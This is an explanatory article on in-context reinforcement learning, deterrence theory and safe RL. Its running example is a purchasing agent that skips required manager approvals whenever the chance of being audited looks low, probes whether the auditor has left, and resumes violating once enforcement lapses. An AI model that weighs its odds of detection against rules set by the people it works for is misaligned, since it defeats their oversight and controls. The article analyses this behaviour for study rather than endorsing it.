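# How AI agents learn from penalties in context, and whether this is deterrence

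## Three ways a penalty can change what an agent does

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or placing orders, with a trained neural network choosing each action. Designers attach penalties to actions they do not want. A penalty is any negative consequence of an action, such as a low score, a cost, a rejection or a fine. During training, a penalty can alter the network itself. In use, the mere prospect of a penalty can lead an agent to hold back. An agent can also meet a penalty in the middle of a task and act differently afterwards, although nobody has altered the network and the agent has made no plan about future penalties. When an agent improves this way, using rewards and penalties recorded in what it reads, researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning. Whether this amounts to deterrence, the effect lawmakers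 hope for from fines, depends on what happens between the penalty and the next action.

A neural network is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers inside that calculation. Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay fixed while people use the network. The weights determine the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The context is everything the network can read when it acts, including its instructions, its earlier actions, their results and any scores it received. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did during it. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company may run thousands of instances of one model at the same time, all with identical weights but each reading only its own context.

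Suppose an agent handles purchase orders, and a rule requires it to get a manager's approval for each one. Complying earns the agent 1 point. Skipping approval lets it finish sooner and earns 3. An auditor checks some of the orders, and if the auditor detects a violation, the agent loses 10 points, for a net of 3 − 10 = −7 on that order. At the start, the agent violates the rule half the time.

### A penalty that changes the weights

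Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The agent acts, the outcome earns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. One of the simplest such algorithms is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. For an episode with a single action, the version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes down to this:

change in θ = α × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(action)

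θ stands for the weights, and π(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and the step size α sets how far each update goes. The baseline is a reference level, usually an estimate of the reward to expect from that situation. The difference in brackets is positive when the outcome was better than expected, which makes the action more likely, and negative when it was worse, which makes the action less likely.

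The smallest possible agent has one weight, θ. This weight is a logit, so the probability of violating is 1 / (1 + e^−θ), which is 0.50 when θ = 0. The gradient of the log probability of violating is one minus the probability of violating, so it is 0.5 at θ = 0. In this example, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the baseline is 0. The agent skips an approval, the auditor detects it, and the reward is −7. θ then changes by 0.1 × (−7) × 0.5 = −0.35, which lowers the probability of violating to about 0.41.

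The same arithmetic covers the other things that could have happened on that order:

| Outcome | Reward | Change in θ | New probability of violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, detected | −7 | −0.35 | 0.41 |
| Violation, undetected | 3 | +0.15 | 0.54 |
| Compliance | 1 | −0.05 | 0.49 |

Undetected violations make the next violation more likely and detected ones make it less likely, so the result of training on these payoffs depends on how often the auditor looks. If the auditor detected every violation, five violations would lower the probability of another from 0.50 to 0.41, 0.32, 0.22, 0.14 and finally 0.08.

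The example uses a baseline of 0 for convenience. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the general result: any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces its noise. In the example, violating and complying have gradients of +0.5 and −0.5 and are equally likely, so the baseline's effect cancels out over many orders.

In longer episodes, the algorithm waits until the agent finishes. For each action, it then adds up all the reward that came afterward and adjusts the weights once. One late penalty of 10 therefore also lowers the probability of the harmless actions before it. Only averaging over many episodes distinguishes the action that caused the penalty from the harmless ones.

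This update doesn't require the agent to represent the penalty. The training program uses the −7 to calculate an adjustment, and the number need never appear among the agent's inputs. The algorithm doesn't need a model of the auditor either. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, it estimates the gradient by running the policy and observing rewards, without calculating how the environment produces them. A large network may still come to represent penalties during training if that helps it earn reward. But the one-weight agent cannot represent them, and it still violates less. Gradient shaping is the term for any change in behavior caused by adjusting the weights so that penalized actions become less likely.

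### A penalty in the context

A penalty can also change what an agent does while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the agent has fifty orders to process in a single episode and skips the approval on the third. The auditor detects this, and a line is added to the agent's context: "order 3, approval missing, 10 points deducted." When the fourth order arrives, the network has the same weights, but its input now includes the deduction. That alone can change the output, and this time the agent asks for approval.

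Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe the contrast in terms of computation. Choosing an action takes a forward pass, in which the network turns its input into an output. Updating the weights usually takes a backward pass as well, which traces how each weight contributed to the result and uses a lot of memory and computation in a large network. Between the third and the fourth order, the network ran only forward passes. Formally, the policy gives the probability of an action based on the current situation and the context, while the weights θ stay constant.

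In the training example, the step size α = 0.1 and the reward of −7 determine the effect of the penalty to the second decimal. No one chose a step size for the change in context, so how much the deduction on order 3 affects order 4 depends on the network's earlier training. The network may use the line about the deduction as evidence of how often the auditor checks, or it may produce the same output with or without that line.

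The deduction affects an agent only while it is in that agent's context. If the context is cleared, the agent goes back to violating half the time. A second instance of the same model is unaffected unless the line recording the deduction is copied into its context, in which case it may change too, although the auditor never penalized it. A weight update, by contrast, changes every instance that runs on the new weights, including those that never dealt with the auditor, and it persists when the context is cleared.

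Learning from a penalty in context depends on when the penalty arrives. If the auditor is slow and the deduction arrives after the fiftieth and last order, the agent has no next action for it to affect, unless someone carries the record into a new context. A training algorithm can still use the same deduction weeks later.

### A penalty in prospect

A penalty can also work before anyone has suffered it. The standard account comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) applied the economist's usual analysis of choice to offenders instead of using special theories of the criminal personality. He assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Expected utility here is the average utility of two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.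 The offender is convicted with probability p and has the gain minus the punishment, and otherwise has the full gain.

For the purchasing agent, with points standing for utility, violating is worth 3 − 10p on average and complying is worth 1, so violating is the better choice when p is below 0.2. Deterrence requires the expected penalty, 10p, to exceed the net gain from violating, which is 2 because the agent gives up the 1 point it would have earned by complying. At a detection probability of 0.1, an agent that makes this calculation skips every approval, and at 0.3 it skips none. The agent does not need to have received a penalty before, but it does need some estimate of p and of the penalty's size, and a way to compare the two options before acting.

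The threshold of 0.2 assumes a risk-neutral agent. For such an agent, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, because only their product matters. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of conviction than to a proportional rise in punishment, and that the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. A risk-averse purchasing agent would therefore begin to comply below 0.2.

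Training and calculation give the same threshold, p = 0.2. Averaged over all the outcomes in the table, the update at θ = 0 changes θ by 0.025 × (2 − 10p), which is negative exactly when p is above 0.2. If an auditor catches three violations in ten, an agent trained by gradient shaping over many episodes will end up complying, and so will an agent that has never been trained on the rule but reads about the auditor and works out the odds. The two behave alike until the odds change. If we tell both that the auditor has left, the calculating agent goes back to skipping approvals, but the trained one-weight agent cannot read the announcement and keeps complying until further training changes θ.

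A single update also does not reflect the odds of being caught. When the probability of detection is 0.1, one violation that gets caught lowers the probability of violating from 0.50 to 0.41, even though training over many orders will raise it. An agent that reasons from the true odds would not change its behavior after being caught once.

Becker's condition is a model of choice, and real agents need not follow it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a purchasing chatbot under an environmental rule. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. In the condition with the smallest fine, also $2,400, the prompt called an audit unlikely, so a calculating agent should break the rule. On Becker's account, a fine of any size can only make violation less attractive.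 But Gemini 3 Flash complied in every run when the prompt commanded compliance and mentioned no fine, and in 34% of runs with the small fine.

### What counts as deterrence

Criminologists have definitions of deterrence that do not depend on Becker's arithmetic. The most careful is from the sociologist Jack Gibbs (1975), which Guan and Lo (2021) quote in full in *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*. Gibbs separated two forms. In absolute deterrence, a person never commits a certain kind of crime, at least partly because they see a risk that it would bring punishment on somebody. In restrictive deterrence, a person who commits the crime cuts back for a time because doing so seems to reduce the risk of punishment. Both definitions require a perceived risk of punishment to be part of the person's reason, so it is not enough that a penalty exists and the act does not happen.

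Gibbs defines deterrence in terms of perceived risk, while other definitions refer to fear. Paternoster, for example, in *How much do we really know about criminal deterrence?*, calls it the omission of a criminal act out of fear of sanctions. Gibbs's wording is more useful for software because it requires an estimate of risk that affects the choice, but not a feeling behind it. Applying the term to software still extends it. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory*, restrict it to legal punishment for crime. They leave even punishments by parents and schools outside their main discussion, though they think the theory may extend to them. Deducting points from a purchasing agent is even less like a court sentence. But the definition's structure still applies to an agent, which is deterred when it refrains from an act because it expects a sanction for it.

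The "because" in the definition excludes other ways that punishment can prevent offenses. Williams and Hawkins, in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence* (1986), contrast a driver who keeps to the speed limit for fear of a fine with someone who refrains from an act because the threat of punishment has led them to condemn it more strongly. Punishment has prevented an offense in both cases, but only the driver is deterred. Gibbs called the other effect normative validation. Gradient shaping also falls outside the definition, because the penalty prevents violations in the one-weight agent without any perceived risk.

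Criminologists also divide deterrence by who receives the punishment. Specific deterrence is the effect on the person punished, and general deterrence is the effect on potential offenders who learn of the punishment. If the auditor docks one instance 10 points and that instance stops skipping approvals for fear of losing 10 more, the deterrence is specific. If other instances read about the deduction and stop for fear of the same penalty, it is general. Williams and Hawkins require fear in both cases, so someone who stops offending after a punishment is an example of specific deterrence only if they stop because they might be punished again. General deterrence also requires a way to communicate the threat. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing programs that deliver explicit warnings to likely offenders, describes general deterrence as depending on communicating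 the threat to the people concerned, and cites an older description of the deterrent threat as "a form of advertising". Shared weights don't communicate a threat, because an update that follows one instance's penalty can change a thousand others without any of them being warned.

Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, argue that a single theory can cover both specific and general deterrence, because people experience both punishment and getting away with it, directly and through others. Including the experience of getting away with it suits the purchasing agent, because its context will contain the violations the auditor missed, each with 3 points beside it, as well as the one that lost it 10 points.

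### Why the context case belongs to neither

The agent asks for approval on order 4 with the same weights θ it had on order 3, and the change in its behavior disappears with the context, so gradient shaping does not explain it. A threat alone does not explain it either, because nobody announced the penalty in advance. The agent broke the rule first and changed its behavior only after the deduction appeared in its context.

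Yet this case shares features with both of the others. The network responds to a recorded deduction only because training gave it weights that make it do so, quite possibly through updates like the one worked above. The deduction may also act as a threat does. If it raises the agent's estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.3, and the agent complies because violating is no longer worthwhile, this fully meets the definition of specific deterrence, all within one episode.

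The agent may also comply without estimating p. A capable language model can infer from "10 points deducted" next to a skipped approval that whoever set the task wants approvals. An agent that complies for that reason has taken the penalty as an instruction. Or the network may reproduce a pattern from its training data, in which a change in behavior usually follows a correction. The agent asks for approval on order 4 under all these explanations, and their predictions differ only later, for instance when the auditor leaves.

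Research on people has faced a version of this problem. Surveys in the 1970s found that people who thought they were likely to be caught reported fewer offenses, and many took this as evidence of deterrence. Williams and Hawkins review the objection that the surveys asked about current perceptions and past offenses, so people who had offended without being caught might have lowered their estimates as a result. Critics called this the experiential effect. When later studies questioned the same people twice, the experiential effect tended to be larger than the deterrent effect. Learning the risk and holding back because of it are separate, and a person or an agent can do either without the other.

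## How a network with fixed weights learns from penalties

If the purchasing agent changes its next choice because of a recorded deduction, its fixed weights must already contain a rule for changing its actions in response to past penalties. Researchers write this rule as π(action | state, history), where the state is the current order and the history is the list of earlier orders, actions and scores.

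A network can read its history without learning anything from it. Run and Ding (2026) propose a test for this in their survey of the field, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. The network gets the same order with two different histories, one full of detected violations and one in which none were detected. If the probability of violating is the same both times, the network isn't using the evidence. To pass, it has to change its behavior in a way that earns more in the situation the history describes.

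### The outer and inner loops

A network with random weights fails this test, so training has to produce the rule. Meta-training trains a network on many tasks so that it can later learn a new task from its context. In the outer loop, an algorithm repeatedly draws a task from a large collection, lets the network act in it, and then adjusts the weights. In the inner loop, the network acts within one task. Its weights stay fixed, and only the history changes, gaining one action and one result at each step.

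For the purchasing agent, the collection could be thousands of simulated departments. The auditor detects one violation in twenty in some departments and nine in ten in others, and the agent is never told its department's rate. If every department had the same rate, the outer loop could train in one fixed habit, as it did with the one-weight agent, and the history would be useless. Because the rates differ, a fixed habit does badly in many departments, so an agent that scores well everywhere has to work out the rate from its own record of penalties.

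### Training on whole trials

Two groups published this approach in November 2016. Both used a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) call a series of episodes on one task a trial. After every action, their network receives the new state, the action it took, the reward and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial begins with a new task. The outer loop uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize reward over the whole trial instead of a single episode.

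The network learns to explore because training maximizes reward over the whole trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this line of work, explains that information from an early episode raises the reward in later ones, so the outer loop favors networks that quickly find out what kind of task they are in.

Duan and colleagues first tried the method on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several "arms" that pay out with unknown probabilities. With 5 arms and 100 choices, the trained network earned 78.7 on average, against 49.9 for random choice and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 choices, the network fell behind, earning 438.9 against 463.7 for the index. When they trained the same architecture to copy the Gittins choices instead, it matched them, so the network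 could carry out the better rule but the outer loop had failed to find it.

They also tested the network in mazes, where it gained 1 point for reaching a hidden target and lost 0.04 points for each step and 0.001 for bumping into a wall. It had two episodes in each maze. In small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. It sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again.

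Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) arrived at the same design independently in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They switched off the outer algorithm by setting its learning rate to zero, so the learning in the inner loop could not depend on it. As a control, they removed only the reward from the network's inputs, and performance on their bandit tasks dropped to chance. The learning in the inner loop therefore depended on the recorded rewards.

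One of their experiments included a real penalty. It was based on a 1949 study in which the psychologist Harry Harlow had monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which covered food. In the network's version, choosing one of two new images earned 1 point and choosing the other lost 1 point. The images kept their values throughout the episode while their positions changed at random. The first choice was a guess, but from the second choice on, a successfully trained network always picked the rewarded image, even if its first choice had lost a point. The one-weight agent, by contrast, changed only a little after a 7-point loss. A single penalty was enough in Harlow's task because in all the training tasks, if one image was wrong, the other was right. However, even with the better of two architectures, only 43% of training runs reached the maximum score.

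The outer loop therefore also builds assumptions about the tasks into the network. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always added up to 1, the networks learned to treat a missed payout on one arm as evidence in favor of the other. They did well on tasks with that structure and worse on tasks where the arms were unrelated.

### Imitating another learner

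A network can also acquire an inner loop without being rewarded for anything. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, started with ordinary reinforcement learning and ran it separately on a large number of small tasks. They saved each learner's complete history, from its first random moves to its final skilled ones. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict every action from the history before it. The quantity it minimizes is

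loss = − sum over all steps of log P(action taken | history so far, current observation)

The learners improved over time, so to predict their later actions, the network has to infer from the earlier actions and rewards how far a learner had progressed. When the trained network acts on its own predictions in a new task, the context fills with its own actions and rewards, and its behavior improves in the same way.

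A penalty does not itself raise this loss. A reward of −7 is just another number the network uses to make predictions. If we distilled the purchasing agents this way, the network would comply after a few deductions because the learners in its data did. In *RL²*, by contrast, the outer loop directly favors networks that lose fewer points.

Laskin and colleagues tested the method mostly in dark rooms, small grids with an invisible goal that the agent can only find by noticing where it gets a reward. One version hid both a key and a door, which gave 6,561 possible tasks. The network trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and still came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new to it. A network trained only on the runs of learners that had already mastered their tasks mostly failed to improve in context, because that data contained no mistakes followed by corrections. The network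 also needed two to four episodes in its context to learn a near-optimal strategy, since a context shorter than an episode rarely contains any improvement to imitate.

A network trained to imitate a learning algorithm can learn faster than the algorithm. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a learner's history, so each episode in the data improved on the last by as much as the learner had in ten, and the network learned at that faster pace. How strongly a penalty affects the network's next choice therefore depends on how the designers prepare the data, as well as on the algorithm that produced it.

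The worst outcome in these tasks was a reward of 0, as in most of the founding experiments on in-context reinforcement learning. Harlow's task and the mazes are exceptions. Losing a point and failing to gain one are mathematically equivalent, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether networks respond equally to both. Some later agents receive penalties as a separate cost signal, with a limit on the total cost.

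### The methods in 2026

Both methods are still in use, and each has known weaknesses. Networks trained by reward on whole trials need a simulator and a lot of training, and the outer loop may miss the best rule, as it did with the 50-armed bandits. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* traces this line of work from *RL²* to the Adaptive Agent, a large system from Google DeepMind.

Algorithm distillation requires complete records of learning, which are hard to produce. The decision-pretrained transformer instead trains on examples that pair a situation and some recorded experience with the best action, which requires knowing the best action. If the records come from mediocre agents, plain imitation produces a mediocre learner. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* trains a second model to estimate which recorded actions were better than average, then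 uses the estimates to give those actions more weight in training.

Larger-scale training has helped with part of the problem. According to *Vintix II* (2026), researchers extended algorithm distillation to several domains at once, but it generalized poorly to tasks outside its training set. The paper instead reports training a decision-pretrained transformer on hundreds of tasks, with clear gains on held-out tasks. Run and Ding point out that most evaluations test only success on new tasks, which is different from adapting when a task changes partway through. Large language models can also change their behavior after reading scores, although their developers mostly did not train them with algorithm distillation or decision pretraining.

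### The purchasing agent as a Bayesian learner

An ideal inner learner would follow Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise an estimate given new evidence. Run and Ding describe many in-context learners as approximating this ideal. The network starts from a prior, meaning how common each kind of task was in training, and then gives more weight to the kinds under which the recorded results are likely. It does not have to store these probabilities, as long as its calculation has the same effect.

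Take an agent that has learned from its training departments that auditors detect about one violation in ten. We can represent its uncertainty as a Beta(1, 9) distribution over the detection probability p. The numbers work like a tally: the agent behaves as if it had already seen 1 detected violation and 9 undetected ones. Each real violation adds to one of the two counts, so the estimate is

estimate of p = (1 + detected violations) / (10 + all violations)

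The agent violates the rule when this estimate is below 0.2, the threshold from the earlier example. The estimate starts at 1/10 = 0.10, so the agent skips the approval on order 1. The auditor detects this, and the estimate rises to 2/11 ≈ 0.18. That is still below 0.2, so the agent also skips the approval on order 2. The auditor detects that too, the estimate rises to 3/12 = 0.25, and the agent complies from order 3 on.

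An agent treated more leniently would take longer to comply. If its violation on order 2 goes undetected, the estimate falls to 2/12 = 0.17. A second detection makes the agent comply only if it comes within the first four violations, because at the fifth the estimate would be exactly 0.2.

The size of the tally determines how much one penalty counts. The three priors below all start from an estimate of 0.10:

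| Prior | Estimate after one penalty | Estimate after two | Penalties in a row before the agent complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 13 |

Meta-training determines how strongly an agent reacts to a deduction. If it trained in departments where auditors were either very strict or absent, it should react to a single deduction, which makes it nearly certain that the department is a strict one. If the departments all had rates close to 10%, it should treat a deduction as bad luck.

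Once the agent complies, it stops learning about the auditor. The auditor reports only the violations it detects, so an approved order adds nothing to either count. If the auditor leaves after order 2, the agent's estimate stays at 0.25 for the other 48 orders, and it asks for approval every time, earning 48 points when it could have earned 144. Two penalties are therefore enough to produce 48 approved orders. The agent can also stop violating because of bad luck. If the true detection rate is 0.1, so that violating earns more than complying, there is still about a 5% chance that the auditor catches two of the first four violations, and the agent then complies for the rest of the episode.

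This trap comes from always taking the action that looks best at the moment. An agent that uses posterior sampling instead draws one possible value of p at random from its distribution and acts as if that value were true. Its probability of violating therefore equals the chance that p is below 0.2, which is 87% at the start, 62% after one detected violation and 38% after two. Because it still violates some of the time, it would eventually notice if the auditor had left. *Vintix II* interprets the decision-pretrained transformer as doing posterior sampling, so an agent built on one should be harder to stop completely than the agent that follows its best estimate.

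### A network with an explicit estimate

In most in-context learners, the Bayesian calculation is an interpretation of what the network does. Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, built one that actually performs it. Their method, SPICE, trains a transformer with several output heads that each estimate the value of every action. The average of the heads becomes the prior estimate, and their disagreement shows how uncertain it is. SPICE converts that uncertainty into a number of imaginary observations, N, which plays the same role as the 10 in the Beta example. During the task, it combines the prior with the n results recorded for an action:

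new estimate = (N × prior estimate + n × average recorded result) / (N + n)

The prior mostly determines the estimate at first, and the recorded results count for more as n grows. SPICE then adds a bonus to each action's estimate. The bonus is larger when the estimate is less certain, and it grows slowly with time, so an action that has gone untried for a while becomes attractive again.

The bonus changes what the purchasing agent does. Suppose N = 10, the prior value of violating is 2 points (3 − 10 × 0.10), rewards typically vary by 3 points, and complying has a known value of 1 point. After two detected violations, the estimated value of violating is 0.5, below the value of complying. But the bonus on order 3 is about 1.28, so the agent violates again. If the auditor catches every violation, the agent violates on orders 1 to 4 and complies on orders 5 and 6. By order 7, the bonus has grown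 enough that the estimate plus the bonus is just above 1, so the agent violates again. If the auditor has left by then, the agent earns 3 points and keeps skipping approvals. If the auditor is still there, the agent loses 7 more points and complies for longer than before.

The bonus lets Berkes and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. In bandit problems, the limit has one part that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds and a fixed part for a misleading prior. A confident but wrong prior therefore adds regret early on but not later. In their tests on five-armed bandits, SPICE performed close to a standard bandit algorithm after training on records of random behavior. A decision-pretrained transformer trained on the same records ended with about a hundred times as much regret. The researchers deliberately chose poor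 training data as a worst case for methods that imitate, so the gap would probably be smaller with better data.

### How long the trial lasts

An agent that tests the auditor loses points now but may gain more later. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how many orders remain. The outer loop adjusts the weights to suit the length of the training trials, so that length affects how readily the trained network tests the auditor.

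Suppose the auditor either detects every violation or has left, and the two are equally likely. An agent that complies throughout R orders earns R points. An agent that tests the auditor by violating on the first order has a half chance of earning 3 points on every order and a half chance of losing 7 and then complying for the rest, which averages 2R − 4 points. With three orders, testing earns 2 points and complying earns 3. With four, they are equal, and with fifty, testing earns 96 and complying earns 50. Meta-training on trials of three orders would therefore produce an agent that never tests the auditor, while trials of fifty would produce one that risks losing 7 points on the first order. If the agent trained on three orders is then given fifty, it has no reason to behave differently unless training also taught it to take the remaining length into account. A discount factor, which makes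 later rewards count for less in training, has a similar effect to shortening the trials.

Wang and colleagues produced this behavior in a bandit with eleven arms and episodes of five choices. One of the first ten arms, which varied by episode, gave 5 points, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1 point, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. Picking one of the first ten at random gave 1.4 points on average and picking the eleventh only 0.55, so an agent maximizing only its next reward would never choose the eleventh. The trained network chose it first and then took the 5-point arm every time.

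Short trials had the opposite effect in the experiments of Duan and colleagues. They built small random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, each of which takes about 140 numbers to describe fully. With 10 episodes per trial, their network beat every hand-designed algorithm they tested, scoring 156 to the best one's 150. With 100 episodes, it lost to the best one, 1,914 to 1,974. They think it won the short trials because it stopped exploring sooner, and there was too little time to learn the whole task anyway.

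So the same penalty can have quite different effects on two agents with the same estimate of p. An agent trained on long trials may accept an early penalty in exchange for information and keep violating after an agent trained on short trials has stopped.

### When the rule changes

So far the auditor's detection rate has stayed the same as the history grew, except when the auditor leaves. Run and Ding study what happens when the rate changes. More history gives the network better evidence if the task is stable, but after a change the older part describes a situation that no longer exists. The network then has to infer which part of the history is out of date.

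Suppose the Beta(1, 9) agent has skipped 40 approvals without being caught, and then the auditor starts checking every order. The agent's tally is now 1 detected and 49 undetected, which gives an estimate of 0.02. It takes 12 penalties in a row to push the estimate above 0.2, compared with two at the start. Run and Ding call this context inertia, because a long record of old results outweighs the new ones in the context. They also describe a related failure called stale imitation, in which the network keeps copying actions that earned high rewards before the change.

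If the agent counts only its last ten orders, it complies after four penalties instead of twelve. But the penalties also drop out of the count as new orders come in. After nine approved orders, only one penalty is left, the estimate drops back to 0.18, and the agent violates again. How long a penalty affects such an agent therefore depends on the length of its memory. Run and Ding make the general point that a network relying only on recent evidence does poorly when an old situation returns, for example if audits come every spring.

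They trace much of the problem to training. If the rule never changes within a training trial, the network learns that old evidence stays valid. To prevent this, the designers would have to include trials in which evidence that used to be useful becomes misleading, and reward the network for changing its behavior. Wang and colleagues had already done something close to this. In their "restless" bandits, the payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the network had to infer from its rewards which kind of episode it was in. It did better than standard bandit algorithms and better than a simple learner that always moved its estimate halfway toward the latest result. When the researchers fitted learning rates to the network's choices, the rates were higher in the fast-changing episodes, which means the network gave old evidence less weight in those episodes.

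How easily the agent can detect a change also matters. Run and Ding's categories range from changes that someone announces to changes that the agent has to infer from unexpected or delayed results. An agent that violates a rule can detect stricter enforcement from its own penalties, but an agent that complies can't detect a lapse, because its record looks the same either way. A penalty in context can therefore keep affecting behavior after enforcement has stopped. An announcement that the auditor has left would end the effect, provided the network has learned to treat announcements as evidence.

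### A proposal about the prefrontal cortex

The outer and inner loops may have a counterpart in the brain. In 2018, Jane Wang and several of her colleagues from the 2016 work proposed that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, learns through two similar loops. In their proposal, dopamine, a chemical that signals when rewards differ from expectations, slowly adjusts the connections between the region's neurons, as the outer loop adjusts weights. Once trained, the region can learn a new task through changes in its activity alone, while its connections stay largely the same.

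*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reviews evidence that a recurrent network trained this way reproduces patterns from experiments on people and animals. One pattern is that people learn faster when rewards are changing quickly, as the network did on the restless bandits. The other comes from the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the reward depends on the place. A learner that repeats rewarded choices will repeat its first choice after any reward. A learner that looks ahead will switch if it was rewarded in the place that its first choice rarely leads to, because the other first choice is more likely to lead there. Wang and colleagues' network switched, although the algorithm that trained its weights did no planning.

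That result is not conclusive evidence of planning. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a learner can produce the same pattern without looking ahead if it represents the situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network did this. Similarly, a purchasing agent that complies after two penalties may not have looked ahead.

Similar behavior also doesn't establish that the brain uses the same mechanism. Hattori and colleagues, whose work *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* cites as further support, found stronger evidence by intervening in mice. When they blocked a form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, the mice no longer got better at learning from one session to the next. Mice that were already experts still learned normally within a session despite the block, which is what the proposal predicts if the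 slow loop works through connections and the fast one through activity. The worst outcome in all of these experiments was a missed reward, so they don't show whether the brain handles punishment the same way.

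## Agents trained to keep costs within a limit

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must avoid doing damage while they work. Researchers in this field give agents a penalty signal separate from the reward. Some recent agents learn from this signal while their weights stay fixed, and each also receives a limit on the total penalty it may incur.

### Reward and cost as separate signals

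This problem is usually framed as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its situations, the available actions, the probability of what follows each action, and the rewards. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a budget, δ. The agent should maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost per episode at or below δ.

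Suppose the purchasing agent's auditor detects three violations in ten, and each detected violation now adds 1 to a cost count instead of subtracting 10 points. Violating still earns 3 points and complying earns 1. With a cost budget of 3 for the fifty orders, the agent can skip the approval on 10 of them, because 10 × 0.3 = 3, and it earns 10 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 70 points. With a budget of 6, it can skip 20 approvals and earn 90 points.

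An agent that maximizes its expected points would not behave this way under a fixed deduction. At this detection rate, it would violate on every order if the deduction were below 2 / 0.3 ≈ 6.67 points and on none if it were above. A budget instead sets the amount of violation, and algorithms for these problems usually search for the deduction that produces that amount. This deduction is called the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The algorithms raise it when the agent's cost is over budget and lower it when the cost is under.

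The limit applies to expected cost, so an agent can exceed it in some episodes as long as it stays far enough below it in others.

### A budget that covers the learning period

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied this framework to agents that learn a new task from their context. Their method is called SCARED, an acronym that has nothing to do with fear. It uses meta-training with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and its objective covers a run of K episodes on one new task:

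maximize E[G₁ + … + G_K] subject to E[C_k] ≤ δ for every episode k

In episode k, the agent earns reward G_k and incurs cost C_k. The limit applies to every episode, including the early ones, when the agent knows least about the task.

The textbook approach would give each episode its own multiplier. The designers would then have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for later episodes would get fewer updates, which made training unstable. SCARED uses one multiplier for all episodes, and it multiplies only the amount by which an episode exceeds the budget:

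training objective = E[G₁ + … + G_K] − λ × (sum over episodes of max(0, E[C_k] − δ))

Suppose the budget is 3, the multiplier λ is 2, and three episodes have expected costs of 5, 3 and 1. Only the first episode is over budget, by 2, so the deduction is 4. Without the max, the third episode's unused budget would cancel the first one's excess and the deduction would be 0. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ in proportion to how far the worst episode is over or under budget. With a step size of 0.1, the excess of 2 raises λ from 2 to 2.2. If the worst episode had been 0.5 under budget, λ would have fallen to 1.95.

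Moeini and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that if these updates leave a policy and a multiplier unchanged, the policy solves the original problem. They do not prove that training reaches such a point.

During an episode, the network also reads a number called the cost-to-go, the amount of cost it may still incur. This number starts at the budget δ, falls by each cost the agent incurs, and returns to δ when the next episode begins. In training, the researchers drew a new budget at random for each task, so the network had to learn to act under many different limits.

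### Obstacles the agent cannot see

The simplest test is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent sees only its own position, so it can find an obstacle only by stepping on it. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, and each step onto an obstacle adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. The agent has 50 episodes in the same grid, with its whole history in context.

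The agent starts in the center. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the center in training and mostly near the edge in testing, so a fixed habit of avoiding the middle would be useless in the test. With the researchers' settings, the weight for randomly placing an obstacle in a cell four squares from the center was about 4.5 times lower than for a cell next to the center in training, and about 4.5 times higher in testing. Other experiments used simulated robots that navigate without range sensors, and simulated walking robots with target speeds that had not appeared in training.

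In all of these environments, the reward per episode rose and the cost per episode fell as the history grew, with the weights fixed. Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with two methods that update the weights on each new task. A version of the meta-learning method MAML with a cost penalty did not become both safe and effective in any environment. SafeMeta earned more reward than MAML in the speed tasks but did not reduce its violations.

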